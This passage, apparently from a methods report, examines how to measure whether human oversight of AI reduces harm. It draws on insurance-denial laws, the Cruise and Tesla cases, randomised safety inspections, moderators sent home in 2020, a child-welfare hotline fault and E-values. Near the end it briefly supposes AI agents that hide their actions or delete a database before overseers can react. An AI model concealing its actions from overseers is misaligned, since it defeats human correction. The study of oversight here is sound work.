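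New reporting duties could distort such a study even more. The Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and in practice this reporting will probably begin at about the same time as the oversight duties. Suppose incidents fall from 100 to 80 a year, while the share reported rises from 30% to 90%. Recorded incidents would then rise from 30 to 72. A comparison group would not correct this, because its reporting has not changed. The researcher would need an outcome that people counted the same way before and after the law took effect, such as deaths or hospital admissions.

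### Laws on insurance denials

Several US states have laws about health insurers' use of AI to deny care. California's took effect in January 2025 and requires a physician or another qualified clinician to make any decision that care is not medically necessary. Maryland's followed in October 2025. Arizona's, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually. Srivastava and Sah had different starting dates like these in mind, but no published evaluation appears to have estimated how any of these laws affected denials or patients.

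An evaluation would have to establish how much changed on the starting date. California already barred anyone except a qualified clinician from denying care as medically unnecessary, and the new law applied that principle explicitly to AI. It also added requirements, such as that the AI use the patient's own medical history. Finding no effect might therefore mean only that insurers had clinicians signing denials both before and after the law took effect. Regulators and patients would like to know whether the clinicians read the files, but neither rule measures that.

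Comparing states can also mislead when their laws start on different dates. Suppose insurers in two states wrongly deny 10 of every 1,000 requests. The first state's law cuts this to 8 in its first year and 6 in its second, as reviewers gain experience. The second state's law starts a year later and cuts its rate from 10 to 8. Both rates fall by 2 that year, so comparing the two states suggests that the second law had no effect. Srivastava and Sah's formula partly relies on such comparisons when it pools many states. Comparing each state that has a law only with states that don't yet have one avoids the problem, but this is possible only until every state has a law.

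A better comparison group may be patients in the same state whose employers self-insure, because federal law exempts those health plans from state insurance rules. The same hospital can therefore treat both patients whose plans the state law covers and patients whose plans it doesn't. The main worry is that one insurance company often administers both kinds of plan. If it introduces clinician review for everybody, both groups will improve and the law will appear to have had no effect.

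The rate of all denials, with or without AI, would be a safer outcome to measure than the number of AI denials or successful appeals. Maryland's law also makes insurers report whether they used AI in a denial, so the number of known AI denials could rise from zero without any change in practice. Successful appeals are easier to count, but patients must decide to appeal, and publicity about a new law may encourage them to do so.

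### The suspension of Cruise's robotaxis

A result can change direction depending on which incident record is used. California suspended the permits for Cruise's driverless taxis in October 2023, after one dragged a pedestrian, and the company then paused its operations. Abraham and colleagues compared the six months before and after the pause. Self-driving incidents in the press-based AI Incident Database rose by 0.37 standard deviations, which they attribute to a surge in media coverage. But Cruise's collisions fell to almost zero in the collision reports that companies must file with the state.

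The rise in the database's incidents after Cruise's cars came off the road was well within what chance could produce. The monthly counts have a standard deviation of about 0.87, so a rise of 0.37 standard deviations is roughly two extra incidents in six months. Someone with only the database might still have concluded that taking cars off the road causes incidents. The fall in collisions is far more credible, but it does not show that Cruise's cars became safer, since they were no longer driving. A study of oversight, in which the cars keep driving, would need collisions per mile from the mandatory record.

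The Cruise case was one of 17 events that Abraham and colleagues examined in this way, including fatal crashes, new regulations and launches. None had a statistically significant effect on the database's counts, and only six of the estimates were in the expected direction. One would expect Uber's fatal crash in March 2018 and its suspension of testing days later to have opposite effects. Both have the same estimate, a fall of 0.68 standard deviations, because monthly counts cannot separate two events in the same month.

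They applied similar methods to deepfakes and found a significant fall in incidents after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020. Broad measures from 2022 to 2024, including the EU AI Act, showed no benefit or an apparent increase. They conclude that rules work when they apply to a platform that can enforce them. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because the database held very few deepfake incidents before 2023, so a handful of cases could produce the early fall. Incidents were surging when the later measures were introduced, and without a comparison group, a useful law introduced during a surge will tend to look harmful.

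### A checklist with near-universal recorded use

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist is a rule that added a human check, and its effects have already been studied. It has the surgical team stop at set points to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compares results before and after the checklist's introduction at eight hospitals around the world. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%.

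Ontario later pressed all its hospitals to adopt surgical safety checklists, and from July 2010 required them to publish their rates of use. The hospitals reported using the checklists in nearly every operation. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The adjusted death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), and complications barely changed.

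The checklist may still have reduced deaths. The interval allows for a reduction of up to about a fifth, and the difference of 0.06 percentage points, if real, amounts to some 60 lives in three months. But the data clearly rule out a fall as large as the earlier one, which would have taken Ontario's death rate to about 0.38%.

Several explanations are possible. The eight hospitals in the earlier study had agreed to take part, and local teams trained the staff, who may have put more effort into using the checklist than they would have under a mandate. The study also had no comparison group, so any other improvements at those hospitals would have made the checklist look more effective. Ontario's patients were at lower risk from the start, which left less room for improvement. Finally, a completed checklist does not show whether the team stopped to talk. This last point is the most worrying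 for AI oversight, because a law can easily produce complete records of human review. A researcher who relied on those records would see full compliance on the day the law took effect, even if the reviews were cursory.

The Ontario study also compared outcomes before and after the change, so an unrelated harmful trend in its hospitals could have hidden a benefit, although three months is a short time for such a trend. Its main advantage was that it covered nearly a whole province rather than a few willing hospitals. It is therefore the better guide to what a mandate would do, even if the earlier study is closer to what a committed team can achieve.

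### Tesla's 2023 recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen drivers' supervision of Autosteer, the part of its Autopilot system that steers. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, had found that the checks on drivers' attention were too weak given what the system let drivers do. Tesla's software update, which most cars received over the internet, added controls and made alerts more prominent.

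In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. It was concerned about crashes in updated cars and about its own preliminary tests of them. Part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. In May, NHTSA told Tesla it had identified 20 crashes in cars with the update.

Those 20 crashes show that the update did not solve the problem, but judging whether it helped requires knowing how far the cars drove with Autosteer on. Tesla has that data, so it could calculate the crash rates before and after the recall.

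Other changes, such as winter weather or later software, could still affect a before-and-after comparison of those rates. A researcher could use the same cars with Autosteer off as a comparison group, since the recall did not alter ordinary driving. But if the new alerts annoyed drivers into switching Autosteer off on difficult roads, the miles with Autosteer on would become easier and the other miles harder. Supervision would then appear to have improved even if drivers had only moved the risk to the miles with Autosteer off. Splitting the miles by type of road would reveal much of that shift. Comparing owners who opted in to the stricter settings with those who did not would be less convincing, because cautious drivers are more likely to opt in.

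## Accidents and random assignment as tests of oversight

Researchers can use thresholds and dated rules only where one changes oversight and little else. Elsewhere, they may be able to use chance. If a lottery decides which firms get an overseer, the firms chosen will, on average, have no riskier AI systems and be no better run than the rest. An accident that affects which firms have an overseer can come close to a lottery if its cause was unrelated to how dangerous their systems were.

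### Instrumental variables

Suppose a regulator lends trained overseers to firms with AI agents. It has 1,000 overseers and 2,000 firms apply, so it draws lots. 200 of the winners never take up the offer, and 200 of the losers are so worried about their agents that they hire an overseer themselves.

| Severe incidents | Won the draw | Lost the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with an overseer | 60 of 800 | 30 of 200 |
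| Firms without one | 10 of 200 | 70 of 800 |
| All firms | 70 of 1,000 (7%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Severe incidents are more common at firms with an overseer (90 of 1,000) than at firms without one (80 of 1,000), because the firms that would get an overseer whether they won or lost the random draw have the riskiest agents. Comparing all winners with all losers avoids this problem, and the rate of severe incidents is 7% among winners and 10% among losers. This 3-point difference understates the effect of an overseer, because winning raised the share of firms with one by only 60 points, from 20% to 80%. Dividing 3 points by 0.6 gives an estimated effect of 5 points.

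The draw is an **instrumental variable**, which is something that changes who gets oversight but has no other connection to harm. If Z is 1 for winners and 0 for losers, A is 1 for firms with an overseer and 0 for the rest, and Y is the harm, then:

effect of A = (average Y if Z = 1 − average Y if Z = 0) ÷ (average A if Z = 1 − average A if Z = 0)

This gives a causal effect under four conditions:

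- The draw changes how many firms have an overseer. If it changes only a few, the formula divides by a small number and magnifies any chance difference between the groups.
- The draw is unrelated to the firms' risk.
- The draw affects harm only through the overseer. This fails if winners also get a free security audit, or if losers respond by capping payments.
- No firm does the opposite of what the draw suggests, hiring an overseer if it loses but refusing one if it wins.

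Researchers can check the first condition in the data and partly check the second by comparing what winners and losers were like before the draw. To judge the other two, they mostly need to know how the draw worked and how firms reacted to it.

The 5-point effect applies only to the firms whose oversight depended on the draw, which are about 60% of firms in this example. It does not measure the effect of oversight at the worried firms that would have hired an overseer anyway, and a regulator may care about those most.

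### Workplace inspections chosen by lot

Safety inspectors usually visit workplaces that have had an accident or a complaint. Inspections therefore look harmful if we compare inspected workplaces with others, and useful if we compare the same workplaces before and after the visit. The same is true of overseers when firms appoint them after an incident.

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency picked some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones, in a study that Levine (2012) described to the US Congress in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, and the benefit lasted at least five years.

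By these figures, the average injury also cost about 18% less (0.74 ÷ 0.906 ≈ 0.82), so comparing average severity would have shown only part of the benefit.

Levine's team used workers' compensation claims instead of the injury logs that firms keep for regulators, because inspectors often tell firms to keep more complete logs. At very large manufacturing plants, reported injury rates more than doubled in the late 1980s after the government fined a few such plants for poor records. An inspection gives firms no new reason to record compensation claims differently.

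The study was not quite a randomised trial, because the researchers did not know which firms had been in the draw. They had to choose the comparison firms themselves, and may have included some that the agency had selected but inspectors had decided not to visit. For this reason, a U.S. Department of Labor review with the same title as the study rates its causal evidence as "moderate". The inspected and comparison firms had similar injury trends before the inspections, so the result is still fairly strong evidence.

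The federal agency, OSHA, ran a lottery with better records. It listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates. If a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, it entered the number it could inspect into a computer program, which chose that many at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.

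This lottery comes close to meeting the conditions for an instrumental variable. Workplaces learned they were on the list only when an inspector turned up unannounced, so the draw itself could hardly have changed their behaviour. Being drawn also made a visit much more likely. According to the online appendix by Johnson and colleagues, inspectors had visited 78% of the chosen workplaces after four years, compared with 28% of the others. Some chosen workplaces were not visited because the inspector could not find them or the office got permission to leave its list unfinished.

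Even with a good lottery, the estimated effect depends on how researchers handle workplaces whose inspections didn't follow it. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supported the study, reports the analysis of 13,251 workplaces that the researchers had planned in advance. Being chosen for inspection reduced injuries that kept people off work by 3% over four years, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Inspectors visited 80% of the chosen workplaces, and dividing by that share gives 4%. But they also visited 24% of the workplaces that were not chosen, and dividing by the 56-point gap gives about 5%. This last estimate is rough because most of those extra visits came late in the period. The 9% in the 2023 article covers a longer period and probably corrects more fully for the extra visits.

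Inspections can also reduce injuries at workplaces that weren't inspected. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017), in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, found that one inspection reduced serious injuries by 2.2% at the same company's other sites. If some of those sites had been eligible for random inspection but weren't selected, comparing them with the randomly selected sites would understate the benefit. The same could happen if a firm is randomly assigned an overseer for one AI agent and then becomes more careful with all its agents.

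Levine also warns about comparing firms by whether they belong to a safety scheme. One federal scheme admits only firms with injury rates below their industry's average. If 100 firms adopt its methods and the methods have no effect, some firms will still have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join. Members will then look safer than other firms and seem to have improved since adopting the methods. A certificate for well-supervised AI would have the same flaw if firms needed a good incident record to get one.

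A safety inspector makes a short visit to look for hazards, and the visit can lead to a fine. This is more like an outside audit of an AI system than continuous monitoring by a clerk who can halt it. The inspection studies are therefore good evidence that outside supervision can reduce harm, but weak evidence about how much an overseer of AI would reduce it.

### When platforms sent their moderators home

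In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent content moderators home because of the pandemic and relied more on automated removal. Human review therefore fell suddenly across a huge number of decisions, for a reason unrelated to how harmful the posts were.

YouTube removed 11.4 million videos from April to June, up from 5.6 million in the previous quarter, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. YouGov reports that users appealed about 320,000 of the removals and that YouTube reversed half of those. In the previous quarter, users appealed far fewer removals, and YouTube reversed a quarter of them.

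YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) reports that appeals roughly doubled from the previous quarter. The number of videos restored on appeal roughly quadrupled, from about 40,000 to 160,000, while removals only doubled, so the share of removals reversed on appeal rose from about 0.7% to 1.4%. YouTube says human reviewers clear millions of wrongly flagged videos each quarter, so they had normally prevented many such mistakes.

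But YouTube also changed its removal policy. Instead of removing only what its remaining reviewers could check, it chose to remove more videos with less accuracy. In areas such as violent extremism and child safety, it knowingly accepted more mistakes, and removals more than tripled. The figures therefore combine the effects of losing reviewers and changing the policy, which violates the condition that the accident affects the outcome only through oversight. The pandemic may also have changed what people uploaded.

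Appeals are also an imperfect measure of mistakes. YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes (penalties against a user's account) for videos it removed without human review. Users then had less reason to appeal, so wrongful removals may have grown faster than successful appeals.

At Facebook, the effect of losing the usual reviewers depended on the type of content. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) reports that action on hate speech rose from 9.6 million pieces in the first quarter to 22.5 million in the second, thanks to better automation. Action on suicide and self-injury content, for which Facebook relied heavily on people, fell from 1.7 million pieces to 911,000. But Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) puts the figure at 5 million for the last quarter of 2019, so most of the decline came before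 the second quarter of 2020, the first full quarter without the usual reviewers.

Instagram's figures give somewhat better evidence because they rose again as Facebook, its owner, rebuilt its review capacity. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) reports that Instagram acted on 277,400 pieces of suicide and self-injury content in the second quarter and 1.3 million in the third. Facebook was also improving its detection software at the time, so reviewers may not account for the whole increase.

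None of these figures measures how much harmful content people saw. Facebook usually estimates this for some categories from how often users view prohibited content. Because it had lost staff, it could not do so for violent content or adult nudity in the second quarter, and it could not always offer appeals, so some of the evidence needed to judge the effects of the staff loss is missing.

The short disruption may also understate the long-run value of human review. Quartz reports that a Facebook policy manager said the company's AI learns from moderators' decisions, and that having fewer of them affected how well it worked over time.

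### A fault in a child-welfare hotline

Some accidents change the AI's mistakes and leave the overseers in place. These accidents can show whether overseers notice when the AI is wrong, but not what would happen without overseers.

In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave staff at its child-welfare hotline a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for risk. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would be taken into care, it labelled the call a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it. The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong data into the tool, often zeros in place of a family's real history, so staff had been seeing some wrong scores without knowing it.

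In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and examined 11,802 calls on which staff had a choice. Staff investigated 66% of calls labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label. An automatic system would have investigated every labelled call, so staff avoided 43% of the mistaken investigations it would have made.

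That figure overstates how well they spotted errors, because they dismissed 34% of all labelled calls. Dismissing a third of the calls at random would have avoided a third of the mistaken investigations. The evidence of their judgement is that they dismissed mislabelled calls at a rate at least nine percentage points higher than correctly labelled ones.

Staff did better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. They investigated calls that should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate however low the displayed score was. The social workers who then visited the families seem to have agreed with the hotline staff. In the 11–15 range, they opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

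The recalculated scores could exaggerate this success, because some of them changed only when information about the adults in a case changed after the call. If an investigation uncovered that information, a call's original score could look too low because staff had investigated the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the zeros did.

The staff also had several advantages. They had heard the call, could look up the correct records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff who had always used the tool might do worse. Most of the errors were also small. Still, the accident provided evidence that would be hard to get otherwise, because deliberately showing wrong scores to people handling real child abuse reports would be unethical.

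### Overseers and discriminatory advice

In an experiment by the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. Some of the advice came from a system designed to be fair and some from one that discriminated. The professionals were equally likely to follow advice from either system, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

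In an earlier conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. So participants overrode the AI quite often, but no more often when it was discriminatory. An incident record that counted overrides would have suggested active oversight in both groups.

According to a summary by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not remove the effect of people's own prejudices. This suggests that fixing the system would have reduced discrimination more than adding another reviewer of the same kind.

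One likely reason the hotline staff caught errors that these professionals missed is that they had more useful information. A wrong risk score conflicts with a family's records, but a discriminatory recommendation may look reasonable on its own. The discrimination appears only across many applicants, so someone who sees one application at a time may not notice it. A reviewer with monthly figures for men and women might do much better, though this experiment did not test that.

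Motives may matter too. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. Hotline staff also had competing demands, but their job was to protect children. Causal power and intention are both among the conditions for effective oversight, and the professionals in the experiment may have had the power without a strong intention to reduce this particular harm.

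### Mammograms with fewer human readings

Random assignment gives a fair comparison, but researchers still have to identify how the groups were treated differently. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening or to screening with AI. Two radiologists normally read every scan. In the AI group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and it also marked suspicious areas for them.

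*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of doctors working with AI, reports that screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, with the same rate of false alarms. It also reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

These results support this combination of AI and radiologists, but they do not show that a second human reader is unnecessary, because the trial added AI and removed some human readings at the same time. The observed rise in detection of 6.7 percentage points could mean that AI added 10 points and removing readings subtracted 3.3. It could also mean that AI added 5 points and removing readings added 1.7, perhaps because radiologists with less to read concentrate better. Separating the two effects would require at least one more group, in which AI marked the scans and two radiologists still read all of them.

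The comparison group also had no AI to oversee. The trial therefore shows which screening method a hospital should use, but not how many people a regulator should require to check a given AI system.

### Testing oversight of AI agents by replay

Researchers can sometimes vary the amount of oversight AI agents receive without waiting for an accident. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 agent systems answer questions about patients' medical records in 750 cases, then calculated how reliable each system would be under different rules for sending answers to a clinician. They could apply every rule to the same saved answers, so they did not have to compare careful firms with careless ones. They could also estimate each case's outcome both with and without review, which is impossible for a real incident.

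Two of the agents were almost equally accurate by themselves, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to reach 76% accuracy, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the second only 29.6%. Part of the reason may be that the second agent's stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. The benefit of a given amount of review therefore depends on the AI as well as the reviewer.

Because this method uses a model in place of the human reviewer, it tests rules for assigning reviews but cannot show whether a tired clinician would spot a mistake. Replay works only if the person checks finished work. If a clerk stops an agent halfway through a task, the agent's later actions change, so the saved run no longer shows what would have happened. Researchers would then have to run the agent again or simulate the intervention.

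Researchers could run an actual trial with the same agents and tasks, randomly assigning which sessions have a human supervisor, what the supervisor can see, and whether the agent waits for approval. They could also plant faults in some sessions and count how many the supervisors catch.

### Why there is no single effect

The studies so far measure several kinds of oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over when an AI system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. A person could be good at one and poor at another. The hotline staff had to detect errors, while the radiologists shared the work of finding cancers.

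Effects vary with the task even within medicine. Sánchez describes a trial in which software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. But in a trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model and the cases were written, but the trial still shows that a person with the final say can discard much of what a more accurate system offers. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice misled even doctors trained in how AI works, so such training does not guarantee good oversight.

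An average across these studies would therefore be of little use, because it would depend mainly on how many of them involved tasks in which people could see the AI's errors and had good reason to correct them. For a firm deciding whether to appoint a clerk, the hotline study is more relevant than the Commission's experiment if the clerk can compare each invoice with reliable records, and less relevant if each bad payment looks normal by itself.

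### Rare and severe incidents

Random assignment removes confounding, but detecting an effect on rare incidents still takes a large sample. Suppose one deployment in 1,000 has a severe incident without oversight, and oversight halves that risk. A trial would need about 47,000 deployments in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the lottery changed oversight at only 60% of firms, as in the example above, the trial would need about 130,000 in each group.

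The Swedish trial shows that even a very large study can leave a lot of uncertainty. Cancers found between screenings affected 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group (about 82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 in the other group (about 93). The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening could have reduced these cancers by 35% or increased them by 18%. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did, but it did not show a reduction.

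Researchers can use more common outcomes instead, such as minor losses or planted errors that the overseer misses. This works only if oversight affects those outcomes and severe incidents in similar ways. In the earlier example where oversight prevented 80% of mild incidents but only half of severe ones, a trial that counted mostly mild incidents would have overestimated the protection against severe ones. A trial could also underestimate that protection if overseers ignore small mistakes and save their attention for dangerous ones.

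Overseers may also be less alert when errors are rare. Hotline staff handled uncertain cases every day, which gave them a reason to stay alert. A clerk who sees one misdirected payment a year could easily stop looking. An experiment with many planted errors would make her more watchful than usual and so overstate her value, while an experiment with a realistic number of errors would need to run for a very long time.

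The hotline staff's success is also weak evidence that people would stop an agent that acts quickly or hides its actions. The staff had time to check the records, unlike anyone supervising an agent that can delete a database in seconds. An agent that hides its actions would be harder to catch than a faulty score that conflicts with a file staff can read.

Future studies of AI could copy the design of the inspection lotteries, although the lotteries' estimates do not apply to AI. OSHA listed more dangerous workplaces than its inspectors could visit, and a regulator with too few AI auditors will face the same shortage. It could send auditors to the most dangerous systems first and choose randomly among the rest. For the results to be useful, it would need to keep a record of every system in the draw, which the California researchers lacked, and measure harm using a source that the auditors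 do not affect.

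## How much hidden bias a finding can withstand

In most evidence on AI oversight, probably no lottery or cutoff will have determined which firms had overseers, so firms with and without them may differ in ways that nobody measured. Researchers can use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how large those differences would have to be to produce the result by themselves. This replaces a general worry about confounding with a specific claim that people can dispute, though it does not remove any bias.

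### The E-value

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed a simple measure called the E-value. It is the minimum strength of association that an unmeasured confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain a finding away. For a risk ratio RR above 1:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If the ratio is below 1, the researcher first inverts it, so 0.5 becomes 2.

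One example is a study in which infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as infants who were exclusively breastfed. The study had not measured whether mothers smoked. The E-value is about 7.2, so to explain the whole result, smoking would have to be about seven times as common among the formula-feeding mothers and also multiply the infants' risk of death by about seven. If either association were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

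A related formula gives the most that a confounder of known strength could distort a risk ratio. If the confounder multiplies the risk of the outcome by D and is T times as common in one group as in the other, the maximum distortion is:

B = D × T / (D + T − 1)

If smoking quadrupled the risk and were twice as common among formula-feeding mothers, B would be 8/5 = 1.6. The true ratio would then be at least 3.9/1.6, or about 2.4.

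Collecting more data does little to raise an E-value. In another of VanderWeele and Ding's examples, breastfed children had 20% less leukaemia, with a p-value below 0.001, but the E-value was only 1.8. A fairly modest confounder could plausibly explain the result, even though chance was unlikely to. A database with ten times as many AI incidents would have the same limitation.

### Applying it to Perez's result

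Perez reports an odds ratio of 3.1 for stops in agentic systems compared with non-agentic tools. This is a convenient test case because it is an adjusted estimate from an incident record, although it concerns autonomy and stopping rather than authority and severity.

Putting 3.1 straight into the formula would give 5.7, which is too high. An odds ratio exaggerates the risk ratio when the outcome is common, and stops occurred in 18% of the non-agentic incidents and 32% of the agentic ones. For outcomes more common than about 15%, VanderWeele and Ding take the square root of the odds ratio first:

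- √3.1 ≈ 1.76
- E-value ≈ 1.76 + √(1.76 × 0.76) ≈ 2.9

The square root is a rough approximation. Converting the odds ratio using the 18% stop rate instead gives a risk ratio of about 2.3 and an E-value of about 4, so 2.9 is the more cautious figure.

The result also has statistical uncertainty, and VanderWeele and Ding recommend calculating a second E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. Perez gives no interval, but the reported p-value below 0.001 implies that the odds ratio's lower limit is at least about 1.6. The E-value for a limit of 1.6 is about 1.8.

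To explain away the main estimate, a confounder would have to be about 2.9 times as common among agentic incidents as among non-agentic incidents with the same type of harm. It would also have to make a stop about 2.9 times as likely.

The one available clue suggests that the stakes of a deployment don't explain the result, even though many of the agentic systems were cars and robots that can kill people. Perez did not measure stakes directly, but adjusting for the closest measure, the type of harm, raised the odds ratio from 2.2 to 3.1. Stakes could still explain the result if they vary a lot within a type of harm, for example between a delivery robot and a driverless car.

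A strong regulator is a more plausible source of hidden bias. California can suspend a driverless-car company's permit, but most chatbots need no permit. Suppose a regulator with this kind of power covered 60% of the agentic incidents and 10% of the non-agentic ones, and tripled the chance of a stop. Even if autonomy had no effect, stops would be 2.2/1.2 ≈ 1.8 times as common among agentic incidents, which is enough to explain the result. These numbers are invented but not far-fetched. Perez's data identify the 58 stops that agencies ordered, so an easy first check would be to repeat the comparison without them. That check would miss any cases in which a company withdrew its own system for fear of a regulator.

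However, whether the regulator is a confounder depends on the question. If California requires the permit because the car has no driver, regulation is one way autonomy leads to stops, so an estimate of autonomy's total effect should not adjust for it.

### Whether E-values mislead

In *Limitations and Misinterpretations of E-Values for Sensitivity Analyses of Observational Studies*, Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019) argue that an E-value adds no information because it is just the risk ratio on another scale. They also argue that no general rule can determine when an E-value is too small.

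Researchers seem to interpret E-values inconsistently. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) reviewed 87 papers with 516 E-values. The median E-value was 1.82 where researchers thought confounding was unlikely to affect the result and 1.88 where they thought it was likely. Only 14 papers reported that confounding probably threatened any of their main conclusions.

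A completely false finding can also have a large E-value. In the earlier example of mature and less mature firms, oversight had no effect but appeared to cut severe harm from 8.4% to 3.6%, which gives an E-value of about 4.1. Maturity produced the whole difference, because severe harm was five times as common at the less mature firms, and those firms made up four times as large a share of the deployments without oversight as of those with it.

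Sjölander and Greenland (2022) show in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?* that small E-values can mislead too. They used Swedish data on 288,253 cancer patients to study whether those who had taken certain painkillers were more likely to receive a psychiatric diagnosis. For the test, they assumed that 14 measured characteristics were the only confounders. The unadjusted risk ratio was 1.24, with an E-value of 1.79, and adjusting for all 14 characteristics lowered the ratio to 1.15.

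Together, the 14 characteristics had associations far stronger than 1.79, with maximums of about 10 for painkiller use and 261 for psychiatric diagnoses. Despite these large figures, the bias in the unadjusted result was only 7%. The maximums compare the most extreme combinations of the characteristics, which few patients have. Several ordinary confounders can likewise exceed an E-value of 5 in combination, so a finding with that E-value is not necessarily safe.

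VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019), in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, accept that the E-value contains no new information, but argue that few people can calculate it in their heads. They compare two imaginary studies that both find a ratio of 1.18, with lower confidence limits of 1.04 and 1.12. Most readers would treat these as similar evidence, but the E-values for those limits are 1.24 and 1.49, and confounders with a strength of 1.49 are noticeably rarer than those of 1.24.

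In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, a response to the review of 87 papers, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) agree that people misuse the measure. They ask researchers to name the confounders they suspect, report E-values for both the estimate and the confidence limit, and compare these with the strength of known confounders. They also note that 52 of 69 comparison papers without E-values did not discuss unmeasured confounding, which may be worse than reporting an imperfect calculation.

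The defence is reasonable for a study that has measured most of the important confounders, but it does not help much with incident records. VanderWeele and colleagues advise researchers to look for other data if they know of several strong confounders that they have not measured. Press-based records omit several, including stakes and maturity, so by that standard a high E-value from such a record would not be strong evidence that authority works.

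### Worst-case bounds for missing incidents

E-values also don't account for incidents that were never recorded. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* suggests using bounds developed by the economist Charles Manski. The researcher works out the answer under the most extreme possibilities for the missing incidents, rather than guessing what they were like.

Suppose 20% of recorded incidents with documented authority are severe, compared with 35% of those without it, a difference of −15 percentage points. Suppose also that 40% of the incidents in each group went unrecorded.

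With authority, the recorded severe incidents make up 0.6 × 20% = 12% of all incidents. The true share is 12% if none of the missing incidents was severe, and 12% + 40% = 52% if all of them were. Without authority, the same calculation gives a range from 21% to 61%. The true difference could therefore be anywhere from 12 − 61 = −49 points to 52 − 21 = +31 points.

So the incidents with authority could be much milder or much more severe than the others. A larger record would narrow this range only if it captured a larger share of incidents. With a recorded difference of 15 points, the bounds exclude zero only if less than about 13% of incidents are missing from each group.

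Extreme possibilities are often implausible, and a weak assumption can rule out many of them. Severe incidents are usually harder to overlook than mild ones, so a researcher might assume that the missing incidents in each group were no more likely to be severe than the recorded ones. A stronger assumption is that every severe incident was recorded.

| Assumption about the missing incidents | Severe share with authority | Severe share without it | Difference in points |
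|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% to 52% | 21% to 61% | −49 to +31 |
| Severe no more often than the recorded ones | 12% to 20% | 21% to 35% | −23 to −1 |
| None was severe | 12% | 21% | −9 |

The middle assumption is enough to show that incidents with authority were milder, though perhaps by only one point. The assumption seems defensible for car crashes, because injuries bring in the police and insurers. It is less convincing for harms that companies can hide, since they have most reason to hide the worst ones, or for slow harms like those in the Dutch benefits scandal.

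The result also depends on how many incidents are missing from each group. If 50% of incidents were missing for deployments without authority and 40% for deployments with it, the middle range would become −23 to +2.5, which includes zero. Researchers could estimate these shares for each group by checking how many incidents in a mandatory record also appear in the press-based one.

Even the narrowest range does not remove confounding. In the recorded data, the ratio of 20% to 35% has an E-value of 2.9. At the least favourable end of the middle range, the shares are 20% and 21%, and the E-value falls to about 1.3. A finding that looked fairly robust to confounding could therefore be fragile once the missing incidents are accounted for.

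### Outcomes that authority could not affect

The E-value and the bounds show how much hidden bias would be needed to explain away a finding, but not whether any is present. To check for it, researchers can use a negative control, such as the warehouse injuries discussed earlier. A firm's general carefulness could affect those injuries, but an overseer of a payment agent could not.

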